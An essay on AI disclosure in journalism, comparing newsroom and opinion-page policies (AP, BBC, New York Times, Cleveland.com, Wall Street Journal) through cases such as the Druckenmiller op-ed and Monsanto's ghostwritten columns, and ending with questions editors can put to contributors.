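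The BBC bases its labelling on the effect on the audience rather than the amount of AI used. One of its staff told EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, that it labels AI where there is any risk of materially misleading people. Examples in IBC, a broadcasting trade publication, include swapping a contributor's face to keep them anonymous, and live text commentaries. The BBC's written guidance, quoted in the same article, is broader, requiring "any use" of AI in making or distributing content to be clear to the audience. Taken literally, that would cover a spelling correction. The narrower test is more practical and usefully focuses on what readers would otherwise wrongly believe. However, applying it depends on what readers currently expect, which an editor has to guess.

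The Associated Press (AP) and The New York Times rely more on limiting how AI is used. In its 2023 standards, AP told its journalists to treat AI output as "unvetted source material" and held them accountable for accuracy and fairness (Barrett, *Standards around generative AI*). MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) lists the uses AP allowed by July 2026: early-stage research, translation, document summaries, transcription, and help with grammar, spelling, headlines and story summaries. A journalist must review all of this work. The list doesn't specify when to tell readers that AI was used. AP announced another update in October (White, 2026, *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI*), so anyone relying on these rules should check their date.

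eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge* reported that New York Times staff may not use AI to draft or significantly revise an article, but that the newspaper encouraged them to use it for summaries, brainstorming and analysing documents. Transparency is one of the newspaper's three stated principles for AI, but it is so broad that editors must decide which uses to disclose.

A Times correction in May 2026 shows that rules of this kind can miss errors introduced during research. An article by the paper's Canada bureau chief had quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, saying something he had not said. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The correction, which Futurism reproduced, read, "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned." Most disclosure rules ignore the research stage, and disclosing the use of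 AI would not have made the quotation accurate.

The German news agency dpa has not published a rule for when an individual story must disclose AI use. Its June 2026 rules require a journalist to create and verify an original piece before AI turns it into something like a summary or an audio script, and a journalist must check again before publication (dpa, 2026). Readers get a general notice that lists tools the agency uses, including ChatGPT, the translation service DeepL and the transcription service Happy Scribe. A reader of a particular story can learn from the notice only that AI might have been used on it, which is true of nearly any story now.

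Press councils dealt with automation before chatbots arrived. Finland's Council for Mass Media said in 2019 that the public has a right to know about news automation, and that outlets should tell readers when they publish automated content. It also said that choices about automation are journalistic choices, which a newsroom may not hand over to outsiders. The council had in mind systems that turn election results or sports scores into text. Its statement fits a story published without anyone reading it first much better than a draft that a reporter revises for an hour.

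These rules work only if the editor knows what the reporter did. The Texas Tribune (2025), a nonprofit newsroom, requires its journalists to tell their editors when they have used tools such as ChatGPT in reporting, and how they independently confirmed anything they learned that way. An editor needs such a rule even if she ends up telling readers nothing, and it takes very little effort to follow.

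### Cleveland.com's AI rewrite desk

In October 2025 Chris Quinn, who edits Cleveland.com and its sister newspaper, the Plain Dealer, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist", and in January he hired Joshua Newman. Newman uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn reporters' notes into articles. He and the reporter then both check the result, especially the quotations, which the software is most likely to get wrong. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes the arrangement in detail.

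The byline depends on how much the reporter did. A reporter who gathered the material gets the only byline, even if software drafted the article, according to CJR. A reporter who did very little, such as forwarding a press release or a meeting transcript, shares the byline with "Advance Local Express Desk", named after the parent company.

In the Washington Post article *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn't Human*, Oremus and Nover (2026) say the shared byline simply means that AI drafted the article. It appeared on stories about an ice-carving festival and a pack of dogs that had been killing chickens. A note at the bottom of each AI-drafted article mentioned "assistance from AI tools" and added that Cleveland.com's staff had reviewed the article.

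These accounts agree about the stories with a shared byline but not about the others. If CJR is right, some AI-drafted stories carry only a reporter's name, and it's unclear whether they carry the note. Quinn probably wouldn't think they needed one. "I look at AI as a tool, like Microsoft Excel is a tool," he told the magazine, adding that his newsroom had never disclosed the use of Excel.

The Excel comparison fails for drafting. A reporter who uses a spreadsheet to total the council's spending still writes the sentence that reports the total, so readers who assume she wrote it are right. Quinn would do better to cite the old rewrite desk, where the reporter at the scene could get the byline for a story someone else had written. That precedent supports giving the reporter the byline, but it is weaker support for leaving other contributions undisclosed, because the rewrite man was a journalist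 who could ask the reporter what she had meant, notice when a quote sounded wrong, and be fired if he made something up.

Like other house bylines, "Advance Local Express Desk" doesn't tell readers how the story was written. The note also somewhat understates the role of the software, which drafted the article, since a reporter who had only used a transcription service could truthfully print the same sentence.

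Quinn argues that the desk gives reporters time. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees Newman's work, said reporters file as many stories as before and have gained a day each week for reporting. She gave the example of Hannah Drown, who used the time to sit at residents' kitchen tables while covering the state's purchases of farmland in rural Lorain County. Drown said the articles don't read exactly as she would have written them, but the model works well if her notes are right. Atassi also said no AI error had reached publication. These claims all come from people who run or use the desk, though the extra day is plausible. An earlier set of AI tools had found more stories than the newsroom expected, which left reporters typing more than ever.

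Most of the objections concerned the use of AI to write, not its disclosure. On 14 February Quinn published a column complaining that an applicant had withdrawn from a reporting fellowship after learning that it involved no writing. Lionel Barber, a former editor of the Financial Times, called Quinn's position "beyond dumb". Oremus and Nover reported that Sam Allard of Axios defended the applicant for not wanting to be "an AI content farmer". The American Press Institute praised Quinn's openness but said he hadn't explained how AI improved the journalism. These critics regard writing as part of the job, presumably because reporters often discover gaps in their knowledge while writing.

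Some in the business disagree. The American Press Institute's *Being ‘Team Human’ when talking about AI* reports that Aimee Rinehart, who manages AI projects at AP, wrote in a Slack discussion that reporting and writing are different skills which one person rarely combines. Gina Chua of the City University of New York's journalism school told CJR that AI can plausibly write simple stories, and does it better when a human looks them over. If they are right, the desk may be a sensible use of reporters' time, but readers would still be wrong about who wrote the story unless the paper told them.

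### Should a byline name a machine?

Cleveland.com could have named the software in its byline. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, recommends this practice. An article composed by AI would have a byline such as "By chatGPT". One written by a person and a machine might say "By Susie Smith and Claude", with the order reversed if the machine was the principal author. He would apply the same openness to automated earnings reports and sports stories, and to human ghostwriters, though he treats op-eds separately.

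The Media Copilot, a news site about AI and the media, already does something close to this. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (2026) carries the byline "The Copilot", and the site notes that such posts are "drafted with AI and then carefully edited by Media Copilot editors". A box below the article lists The Copilot as author and Romy Abu-Fadel, a journalist, as editor. A reader who gets to the end knows who wrote the article and which person checked it, which is more than Cleveland.com's note provides. The site undercuts this a little by giving the software a first-person biography and by listing both The Copilot and Abu-Fadel as writers in the article's metadata, the hidden description that search engines and social networks use.

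Sometimes an AI system is credited only in a web article's metadata. For example, the metadata of Media Innovation's report on the Asahi Shimbun's AI rules gives the author as "AIbot". The metadata is therefore worth checking, along with the visible byline, to find out how an article was made.

Medical journals take the opposite view. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship, and an author must meet all of them:

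1. a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the paper, or revising it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version the journal will publish;
4. agreement to be accountable for the whole work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

A language model can arguably meet the first two ICMJE criteria for authorship, contributing substantially to the work and helping to draft it, but it cannot give binding approval to a paper or answer for it afterwards. Since 2023 the ICMJE has said that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

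The ICMJE still asks authors to disclose AI use, in the acknowledgments if it helped with the writing and in the methods section if it helped with data, analysis or figures. *JAMA* and its sister journals updated their policy in 2026 with guidance on when and how to disclose particular uses, and repeated that authors are responsible for everything they submit, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). Medical journals therefore use authorship to show who is accountable for a paper, and disclose how it was produced elsewhere in the text.

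News bylines have never been as strict as the ICMJE's authorship rules. Under those rules, drafting help alone doesn't make someone an author, whereas Bragg got a byline mainly for writing. Newspapers also print "Associated Press" where a reporter's name would go. Tofel could fairly reply that a byline has always partly stated who produced the words, and that "By chatGPT" does so truthfully. The publisher remains responsible whatever the byline says.

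The medical approach still seems better for most news stories. "By Susie Smith and Claude" presents the two as equals, though only Smith can be held accountable for the story. It also doesn't show whether Smith spent a week reporting or typed one prompt. And because Claude is an ordinary first name, some readers would assume that Smith had a human colleague. A byline for Smith, with a contributor line stating that AI drafted the article from her reporting, gives readers more information and keeps the accountable person's name in the usual place.

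There is a precedent for crediting software, from 2014, when AP began using it to turn company results into short earnings stories. AP ended these stories with a line that named the data supplier and credited Automated Insights, the software's maker, with generating the story. If nobody reported or checked a piece, a human byline would be false, and the honest choice is to credit the machine. Readers would also need to know which desk handles complaints.

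### A council story, step by step

The differences between these policies are easier to see in a single article, such as the story about a council's vote to cut a bus route. The reporter attends the meeting, and software transcribes her recording. A model summarises a 300-page budget and points her to the pages on buses. She gives the model her notes, and it writes the first draft. After she revises it, another tool corrects the grammar and trims some sentences. A model then suggests a headline, which an editor accepts. The reporter and her editor check everything.

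"Yes" and "no" in the table show whether the newsroom would have to tell readers about that step. "Allowed" means the reported rules permit the step but don't mention disclosure. Several answers are judgement calls because the policies use general terms.

| Policy | Transcription | Document summary | First draft | Copy edit | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, July 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Not among the permitted uses | Allowed | Allowed |
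| New York Times, staff | No rule reported | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if it significantly revises the article | No rule reported |
| BBC, "materially misled" test | No | Probably not | Probably yes | No | Probably not |
| Asahi Shimbun | No | No | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| dpa | General notice | General notice | Forbidden as the original version | General notice | General notice |
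| The Austin Chronicle | No | Probably not | Forbidden | Only if "meaningful" | Forbidden |
| Cleveland.com | No rule reported | No rule reported | Yes by one account; by another, perhaps only if the reporter did little | No rule reported | No rule reported |
| Paris Charter | Probably not | Only if it significantly shaped the story | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Finnish press council, 2019 | No | No | Only if the outlet publishes it automatically | No | No |
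| Tofel | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, in the byline | No | Unclear |

Nearly every policy treats the first draft as the step that matters, and either requires newsrooms to disclose AI drafting or forbids it. Readers should be able to assume that a person wrote an unlabeled story if the newspaper forbids AI drafts, but they can't assume this if it has no rule, and the two stories look the same. A reporter who breaks a ban also has a strong reason to hide it, whereas one whose newspaper allows labeled AI drafts can simply disclose the AI's role.

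If people did the same jobs, nobody would credit a typist for the transcript, or name the copy editor or the headline writer. A colleague who wrote the story from the reporter's notes would probably share the byline today. In these cases, the human norms and the AI rules mostly match. They differ on the budget summary, because a researcher who read 300 pages might well get a contributor line, while almost none of these policies would call for mentioning a model that did the same.

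Often that is fine, since the researcher's credit is partly a reward. If the reporter opens the budget at the page the model found and reads the line about buses herself, the model has worked like an index, and readers lose nothing if she doesn't mention it. But if she also writes that the budget contains no other transport cuts, that claim depends entirely on the model's reading, because no human has read all 300 pages. She should check it with the council's finance office, tell readers how she reached it, or leave it out.

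Transcription can also need disclosure if it replaces attending an event. Eileen O'Reilly, who oversees standards at Axios, told CJR she hopes AI summaries of council and school board meetings will help reporters find stories at meetings nobody covers now. The reporters would then make calls and investigate. Chalkbeat Indiana, an education newsroom, uses AI to transcribe some meetings but still attends key ones in person, according to Poynter (2026). Both are sensible ways to work with small staffs. But a reporter who stays home and works from a transcript of the council's video shouldn't suggest in her story that she watched the councillors vote. That was the complaint against Bragg's dateline, and it applies even if she wrote every word herself.

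Newsrooms disagree most openly about headlines. AP allows AI help with them. Axios lets AI suggest stronger headlines for a reporter to edit, although it bans AI-generated text. The Austin Chronicle forbids AI headlines. Readers have never known who wrote a headline, so an editor who picks one from a model's suggestions misleads them very little. But a bad headline can still libel someone, so the editor has to check it as carefully as the article.

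### Where copy editing ends

Tofel would disclose substantive editing by AI but not copy editing. He admits that the two lie on a continuum, but thinks most journalists can tell them apart. He would also disclose AI cuts that alter the substance of a piece, but not those made to fit the space.

In the bus story, a request for copy editing could change what the story reports. If the reporter wrote, "The cut could leave some older residents without a way to reach the clinic, two riders said," a tool asked to tighten the sentence might return, "The cut will leave older residents unable to reach the clinic." The new version presents two riders' worry as fact. Similarly, a cut made only to save space may remove the mayor's reply. The editor has to compare the two versions to classify an edit, because she can't tell from her instruction or the number of words changed whether the meaning changed.

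In this case she should restore the riders' attribution, because disclosing that software removed it wouldn't excuse leaving in a mistake she has already found. Disclosure makes sense for large changes she decides to keep, for example when a model has restructured the story, replaced the opening or reworded most of the sentences.

Some newsrooms avoid the distinction by banning AI editing. CityBeat, another small outlet, publishes no text that AI has edited. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) reported that The New York Times told its freelancers they may not use AI to "clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing, while Times staff have approved tools and separate rules. A ban is easier to state than a threshold, and it suits freelance work because editors can't see how it is done. Read literally, a ban may also cover the grammar checkers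 built into word processors, which many people use without thinking of them as AI.

Axios takes the opposite approach. Its standards team built a tool called Axiomizer, originally on OpenAI's software, that suggests sharper sentences and tidier grammar before a reporter sends copy to an editor. Axios states in its policy that it creates no text with generative AI. Both can be true only if a sentence that software suggested and a reporter accepted counts as the reporter's own. That is reasonable for an occasional sentence, and newsrooms have always treated human copy editors' suggestions that way. It is much less reasonable if the reporter accepts a suggestion for every sentence in the story.

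One objection to Tofel's line is that human editors routinely make substantive changes without being named. He thinks it makes no sense to require disclosure of a machine's help while concealing a person's, and he is right about ghostwriting. But there is a reason to treat human and machine editing differently for now. Readers expect a newspaper's editors to change some stories a great deal, but they have no settled expectation that software has rewritten them. If such rewriting becomes as familiar as human editing, the case for disclosing it will weaken.

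Until then, an editor who wants to apply the line consistently should ask reporters to keep their last version written without AI and compare the finished story with it. Comparing each version only with the previous one can make each of five rounds of light polishing look like copy editing, even when almost none of the reporter's own sentences remain.

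## Handling opinion pieces written by someone or something else

Opinion editors can rarely compare drafts like that, because outside contributors send in finished copy. The person named on an op-ed often didn't write it. Editors have known this for decades and have tolerated it, though the same practice would cause a scandal on news pages.

### Why opinion pages accept ghostwriters

The New York Times introduced its op-ed page more than half a century ago to give members of the community a voice. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, a post on his media blog, complains that the signatory's staff or an outside consultant now often writes the piece. The ghostwriter talks to the politician, executive or charity head, writes a draft and sends it to them for approval. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) describes the same custom, in which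 junior staff or public relations firms write the piece and nobody tells readers.

The custom is reasonable because people read a senator's op-ed about a treaty to learn what she thinks of it. They still learn that accurately if she told an aide what to argue, then read and approved the draft. She also remains accountable for the article, since opponents can quote it against her for years. Readers of a news story, by contrast, depend on the reporter having seen and heard what it describes, which is why Rick Bragg's reliance on a stringer ended his career at the Times.

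Kennedy recalls that during Joe Biden's campaign for the 1988 presidential nomination, nobody minded that he used his speechwriters' words, but using those of Neil Kinnock, the British Labour leader, drove him out of the race. This is surely partly because speechwriters agree to let others use their words, and Kinnock hadn't. The passage Biden used also told the story of Kinnock's family, so he couldn't honestly adopt it as his own.

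Ghostwriters of books usually get some credit. According to Fortune (2026), their names may appear on the cover or, less directly, among the friends and consultants in the acknowledgments. An op-ed has no acknowledgments, and the note at the end normally describes only the named author.

### Monsanto's draft for a Forbes columnist

Henry Miller, a physician and fellow of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, wrote columns for Forbes.com. On 23 February 2015, Eric Sachs, who led science policy at Monsanto, emailed him to suggest a column defending glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, was about to assess glyphosate, and Sachs ideally wanted the column to appear before the agency reached its decision. The next day, Sachs (2015) told colleagues that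 Miller had agreed. A Monsanto team would supply a draft, and "Henry will edit/add to make it his own."

Miller said he would write the column "if I could start from a high-quality draft", according to a New York Times story reposted by the campaign site GMWatch. Forbes published it under his name in March 2015, with its standard statement that contributors' opinions are their own. *Spinning Science & Silencing Scientists* (2018), a report by the House Science Committee's Democratic staff, found that the published text was largely unchanged from Monsanto's draft.

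The emails became public in August 2017 through a lawsuit against Monsanto. Retraction Watch's *Unearthed emails* (2017) reported that they led Forbes to remove everything Miller had written for the site and end the relationship. Miller had broken the contract that Forbes said its contributors sign, which requires them to disclose potential conflicts of interest and publish only their own original writing. In a CBS report that GMWatch also reposted, Monsanto argued in its defence that the piece was not a peer-reviewed paper, just "an op-ed we collaborated with him on".

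Monsanto was partly right. Miller was a real person who approved the text and took the consequences, and he very likely believed what he signed, since three years earlier he had written in Forbes attacking a study critical of Roundup. His column met the conditions that excuse a senator's ghostwritten op-ed. But readers were mistaken about both who wrote it and whose interest it served, and the usual tolerance for ghostwriting covers only the first mistake.

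Either mistake can occur without the other. Suppose Miller had explained his views to an assistant at Hoover, who wrote them up with no help from Monsanto. Readers would have been wrong about who wrote the piece, but few would have cared. Now suppose Monsanto had proposed the subject and the timing, and Miller had written every word himself but told nobody about the company's role. Readers would still have mistaken a company's message for a scholar's independent judgement.

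An AI disclosure covers only who or what wrote the words. Readers would have learned nothing about Monsanto from a note that Miller had used a chatbot. A contributor who works alone with a chatbot may hide much less that matters to readers than one who signs a lobbyist's draft.

### A safety review with borrowed names

Scientific journals are much less tolerant of ghostwriting, and another Monsanto case shows why. In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a safety review of Roundup and glyphosate by three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. In 2015 William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, proposed by email that the company save money by "ghost-writing" parts of a new paper, which outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He reminded colleagues that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review that way. KQED, a San Francisco public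 broadcaster, ran a story on the emails when they became public.

Some of the scientists named in the emails said they would never do such a thing, and the House Democrats' report acknowledges that a medical school's brief 2017 inquiry found no evidence of ghostwriting. The journal still retracted the review in 2025. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, the researchers who had requested the retraction that July said they were troubled to be the first to ask. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that the publisher was investigating two more papers in June 2026.

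The signatories' approval doesn't make a paper like this acceptable. An op-ed presents the signatory's opinion, which she knows even if someone else writes it down. But a safety review is supposed to report what independent experts concluded after examining the studies. If the manufacturer's employees did the examining, the experts' signatures are misleading even if they agree with every line. Some op-eds also make claims of this kind, such as when a doctor writes that she has reviewed the evidence on a drug, and editors should hold those to something closer to the journals' standard.

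### Stanley Druckenmiller's op-ed

On 24 August 2026, The Wall Street Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak" by Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor. He criticised Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, for buying long-term government bonds to hold down their yields. The two had worked together under the financier George Soros, and people sometimes describe Druckenmiller as Bessent's mentor, so the article was bound to attract attention.

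Readers quickly noticed phrases typical of chatbots, such as "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice." Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, posted a result from Pangram, an AI detector, which classified the entire text as AI. On Tuesday Druckenmiller told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that "of course" he had used AI (*Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*). He said he now wrote everything with it, for the same reason he used a calculator in maths. He denied that it had written the whole piece and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. "My name is on the piece," he added. "It's my message."

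Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's opinion pages, defended Druckenmiller the same day. His test is whether a contribution reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has "the standing and credibility to make it". Gigot said the Journal had known Druckenmiller for many years and nobody could doubt that this was his genuine opinion.

Nover (2026) reports in the Washington Post story *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* that the Journal did not tell readers about the AI when it published the op-ed and added nothing after the admission. A company spokeswoman told Nover that the newsroom follows different standards from the opinion pages. In its public statement on AI, the newsroom lists data-driven investigations, article summaries and translations among its uses, and promises that a journalist reviews any work with AI input before publication.

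Roush (2026), in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, quoted at length from a column Gigot then wrote about the affair. Gigot's own staff may not let AI draft a column or editorial, because readers need to know that the staff aren't "subcontracting our ideas or prose". He said young writers should learn to write for themselves or leave the business. He argued that outside contributors are different because they aren't professional writers. Many politicians and chief executives already employ speechwriters, he said, and he asked, "How different is that from using AI to streamline an essay?"

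He doubted that a disclosure rule would work, according to a summary in the Greek newspaper To Vima, because editors might have to question every contributor about exactly how they had used a chatbot. He accepted that the episode might tempt some people to submit lazy AI-generated work, and said his team would keep trying to catch and reject it.

*The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reported that some of the Journal's reporters and their union worried about the precedent. Gigot called his critics "media hall monitors". Jason Calacanis, a technology investor, thought it "unforgivable" that the op-ed hadn't disclosed the AI in its first sentence. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at Poynter, told Nover that audiences want to know whether a person or a chatbot wrote what they are reading. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026)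 reported that financial readers paid more attention to the substance. Sahm joked that leaving the job to AI was an extra insult to Bessent.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Laurels and Darts* (2026) blamed the editors more than Druckenmiller, who had probably assumed that someone would object if AI were a problem. Its columnist, Susie Banikarim, also rejected his comparison of AI to a calculator, which can do a sum but can't build a financial model or choose its assumptions. A language model can build an essay's argument and choose the assumptions behind it.

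### What Gigot's test leaves out

Gigot was probably right about Druckenmiller, whose views on government debt were well known before chatbots existed. The test is harder to apply to other contributors. An editor can look up their standing, but can't tell from a submission whether the argument is their own. Gigot relied on a long acquaintance with Druckenmiller. An editor has no such history with a school nurse sending in her first op-ed, so in practice the test favours famous people.

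It also does little to expose hidden interests. Miller had standing. A strict reading of "original argument" might have excluded his column, since Sachs had supplied the thesis, but the column would easily have passed as his "genuine opinion", the phrase Gigot used to vouch for Druckenmiller. When an investor writes about Treasury yields, it is arguably more important for readers to know whether he would gain from rising yields than what software he used.

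Most importantly, the test covers whether to publish a piece but not what to tell readers about it. Gigot could have applied it as he did and still published the op-ed with a sentence about the AI. In the Journal's opinion section, a staff columnist's byline is a promise that the columnist wrote the words, but an outside contributor's byline is not, and nothing on the page explains the difference.

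Gigot also wrote that he suspected human staff had helped Druckenmiller with earlier pieces. If he only suspected it, presumably nobody at the Journal had asked. Tofel thinks the Journal was mostly right to defend the op-ed, but also that op-ed editors have "a responsibility for knowing who or what has done the writing".

### Stricter rules at other newspapers

Earlier that August, the Financial Times had treated a smaller use of AI far more severely. A column on President Trump's tariffs by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, seemed machine-written to readers. The paper added a note at the top saying that "AI was used to condense a longer draft of this column" before he submitted it, and that the paper's code of conduct prohibits AI in the writing process.

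Tofel doubts that it makes sense to forbid people to condense their own work with AI, given that Microsoft Word has long suggested changes to sentences. Newspapers also don't normally print a note when a press officer shortens an executive's draft. But condensing can mean anything from deleting three paragraphs to rewording every sentence, and readers can't tell from the Financial Times's note which happened to Hausmann's column. Even so, the newspaper told its readers more about that column, which Hausmann had first written himself, than the Journal told its readers about Druckenmiller's.

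After the Druckenmiller affair, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business, contacted opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers for his article "Are newspaper opinion sections embracing AI-written op-eds?" None of those who replied was willing to follow the Journal, according to Abu-Fadel. This result is slightly less decisive than it sounds, because any editor who quietly accepted AI-drafted work had good reason not to answer that week. The table combines the editors' answers with rules that Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*.

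| Opinion section | Rule for outside contributors | How the rule has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | AI allowed if the argument is the author's own and the author has standing | Defended Druckenmiller and added no note |
| Financial Times | No AI in the writing process | Learned about Hausmann's AI use only after publication |
| New York Times | No AI in developing or drafting guest essays | Readers have accused contributors, at least one of whom denies it |
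| Washington Post | Writers confirm that neither AI nor editing software created or manipulated the piece | One contributor openly described using ChatGPT |
| Los Angeles Times | AI allowed for research and reporting, but no generated text | No case reported |
| USA Today | Only basic spelling and grammar checks | No case reported |
| Chicago Tribune | Opinions "crafted and honed by humans" | No case reported |
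| Denver Post | Screens submissions with Grammarly's AI detector | Its editor is certain that AI-written pieces have got through |

Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, told Semafor that he based an August essay for the Washington Post on his own thinking, then used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments, check the grammar and submit the piece. The Post's rule seems to forbid all three uses. But if taken literally, it also covers ordinary spell-checkers, as does the Times's ban for freelancers. Many honest contributors must therefore have confirmed something untrue without noticing, which makes the confirmation weak evidence when it matters.

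### Is AI just another ghostwriter?

Gigot's question about speechwriters is the best argument for publishing AI-drafted op-eds without disclosure. Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. An editor may publish a ghostwritten op-ed without telling readers, provided that the signatory adopts the argument, approves the text and takes the consequences.
2. Someone whose op-ed was drafted by AI can do all of that.
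3. A human ghostwriter contributes nothing else that editors or readers depend on.
4. Readers of op-eds expect signatories to have help, and don't mind what kind.
5. So an editor may publish an AI-drafted op-ed without telling readers.

Druckenmiller clearly approved his text and accepted the consequences. Adopting an argument requires more than approving the draft, because the signatory must also hold the view. A ghostwriter normally starts by asking clients what they think, whereas someone can give a chatbot only a topic and receive a thesis, three reasons and a conclusion. Requarth (2026) warns in *Feels like thinking* that writers will insist the ideas are their own when the scientific evidence suggests they may be unable to tell. If he is right, an author's sincere assurance is weaker evidence of whose ideas they are than Gigot supposed.

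But an executive who reads a clever draft by a press officer can just as easily come to believe that he always thought so. Whether the help came from a person or an AI, an editor can test whether the author really holds the view by calling to ask for the main argument and the best objection to it. Druckenmiller would have done that easily. Someone who can't do it shouldn't be signing the piece.

A good human ghostwriter also argues back. A blog post by Bospar, a public relations agency with an interest in the matter, compares the job to "a polite interrogation" in which the writer removes debunked statistics and claims the executive can't support. Some go further and object to being left uncredited. In 2015 Monsanto assembled a panel of experts to dispute IARC's finding. It left John Acquavella, a former employee working for it as a consultant, off the list of authors because of his past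 employment. "We call that ghost writing and it is unethical," he told Heydens, and he sent him the ICMJE's rules on authorship. Monsanto later listed Acquavella as an author.

A language model can point out a weak statistic too, and an author who asks it for criticism may get more than a nervous junior aide would offer. Unlike a person, it can't resign, insist on being named or take a reporter's call. But this difference is easy to exaggerate, because ghostwriters usually work for the person or company whose case they are making, and an editor can't question a ghostwriter she doesn't know about. Monsanto's staff set to work promptly on Miller's column, and their role was exposed by a lawsuit rather than by a ghostwriter with misgivings.

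The argument is weakest on how much work ghostwriting takes. Heydens wanted his colleagues to write the new paper because that was cheaper than paying outsiders, but it still took scientists' time. Monsanto's plan for answering IARC also called for outside experts to "blog, op/ed, tweet" in its support, and each extra op-ed meant more work for a human writer. With a language model, an agency could draft fifty op-eds in an afternoon for fifty willing signatories, each with its own style and local examples. Every signatory might sincerely agree with every word, and each piece could pass Gigot's test. Readers of fifty newspapers would mistake one campaign for fifty independent opinions. Michael Socolow, a media historian at the University of Maine, had something like this in mind when he complained that the Journal was making its opinion section "fungible".

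That hadn't happened at the biggest papers by August, when Semafor checked 310 recent guest pieces with Pangram, which classified 10 as AI. Cheap drafting also has a benefit, because it gives the school nurse the kind of help that a chief executive has always paid for. Dhawan (2026) objects in *AI writing is A-ok if you’re a billionaire* that critics forgive a financier for using AI, though an accusation of AI use can wreck a novelist's book deal.

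Tofel thinks readers roughly understand how op-eds by presidents and chief executives come about. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host, remarked that underlings used to write entire op-eds for prominent people without much controversy. Both claims are plausible for people like Druckenmiller. Readers are much less likely to expect help with the writing when a psychotherapist describes what she has learned from her patients, or a widow describes a hospital's mistakes. Kennedy tolerates uncredited speechwriting because speakers at least have to deliver the words, and so may engage with them more than they would with an op-ed. Even readers who expect such help may not accept it, just as most people expect advertisements to exaggerate but would rather they didn't.

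The analogy with ghostwriting is therefore a fair reason for an editor to consider an AI-drafted op-ed from someone who plainly holds the view, but a much weaker reason not to disclose the AI, because that argument depends on it having been right not to disclose human ghostwriters.

### The case for disclosing both kinds of help

Kennedy rejects that assumption. He dislikes both AI commentary and undisclosed ghostwriting, and would require disclosure if either a ghostwriter or AI wrote a chief executive's op-ed. He thinks this would be fair to readers. He also hopes it would weaken these op-eds, because he thinks people who can't be bothered to write their own arguments deserve less attention.

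Fairness to readers is the better of his reasons. Druckenmiller's claim about bond yields is right or wrong no matter who wrote the sentences, and if editors treat disclosure as a punishment, contributors will lie to avoid it. Kennedy and Tofel disagree less than they appear to. Tofel would generally treat human and machine help alike. For op-eds, he would let both go undisclosed, provided the editor knows the facts and the signatory stands behind every word.

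News organisations already publish op-eds that communications staff have written or heavily edited for executives and officials. Helen Jung, an opinion editor at The Oregonian, said in Benton's survey that it would therefore be hard to justify forbidding ordinary contributors to polish their own writing with AI. She would not, however, let AI generate the argument or the draft.

Her concession about polishing is sensible, but the rest of her rule keeps some of the unfairness she noticed. A hospital executive can submit a draft that his press office wrote from scratch, while a patient can't submit one that a chatbot wrote from her notes. An editor could treat them equally by banning ghostwritten op-eds too, but would probably lose most politicians as contributors. Disclosing both kinds of help would lose fewer contributors. The executive and the patient could both be published, and readers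 would know that neither had written the sentences.

Dhawan wants a more elaborate disclosure, which she calls "proof of sweat". Every op-ed, news feature, novel and college essay would carry a bibliography that lists its sources and explains how AI took part. The list of sources would help an opinion editor check facts, but few readers will study a bibliography under a 700-word column. Readers also don't really need to know how much effort a piece took, since more effort would not have made Miller's column more honest.

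Gigot's practical objection, that editors would have to interrogate everyone, is weaker than it sounds, because Forbes already had its contributors sign a contract and the Washington Post already asks guest writers for a confirmation. Even ghostwriters have accepted the principle among themselves. Guidelines from Gotham Ghostwriters, a New York agency, make clients responsible for telling their ghostwriter about any use of AI, and call for openness on both sides. An editor only needs to get each answer in writing, not investigate it, so that she has clear grounds to act if it turns out to be false, as Forbes did.

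### Questions to ask a contributor

These questions fit in one short email. An editor should ask them of every outside contributor, including famous ones, before accepting a piece.

| Question | Answer | What the editor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone suggest this piece or ask you to write it? | No | Carry on |
| | A company, campaign or agency did | Tell readers which one, or turn the piece down |
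| Do you, or anyone who helped you, stand to gain if readers agree? | Yes | State the interest with the article, whoever wrote the words |
| Who or what wrote the first draft? | The contributor | Ask about later changes |
| | An aide or a hired writer | Get that person's name and employer, and tell readers the signatory had a writer |
| | AI | Decline if the paper bans it; otherwise test the argument by phone and tell readers |
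| Did AI change your own draft? | Spelling and grammar only | No disclosure needed |
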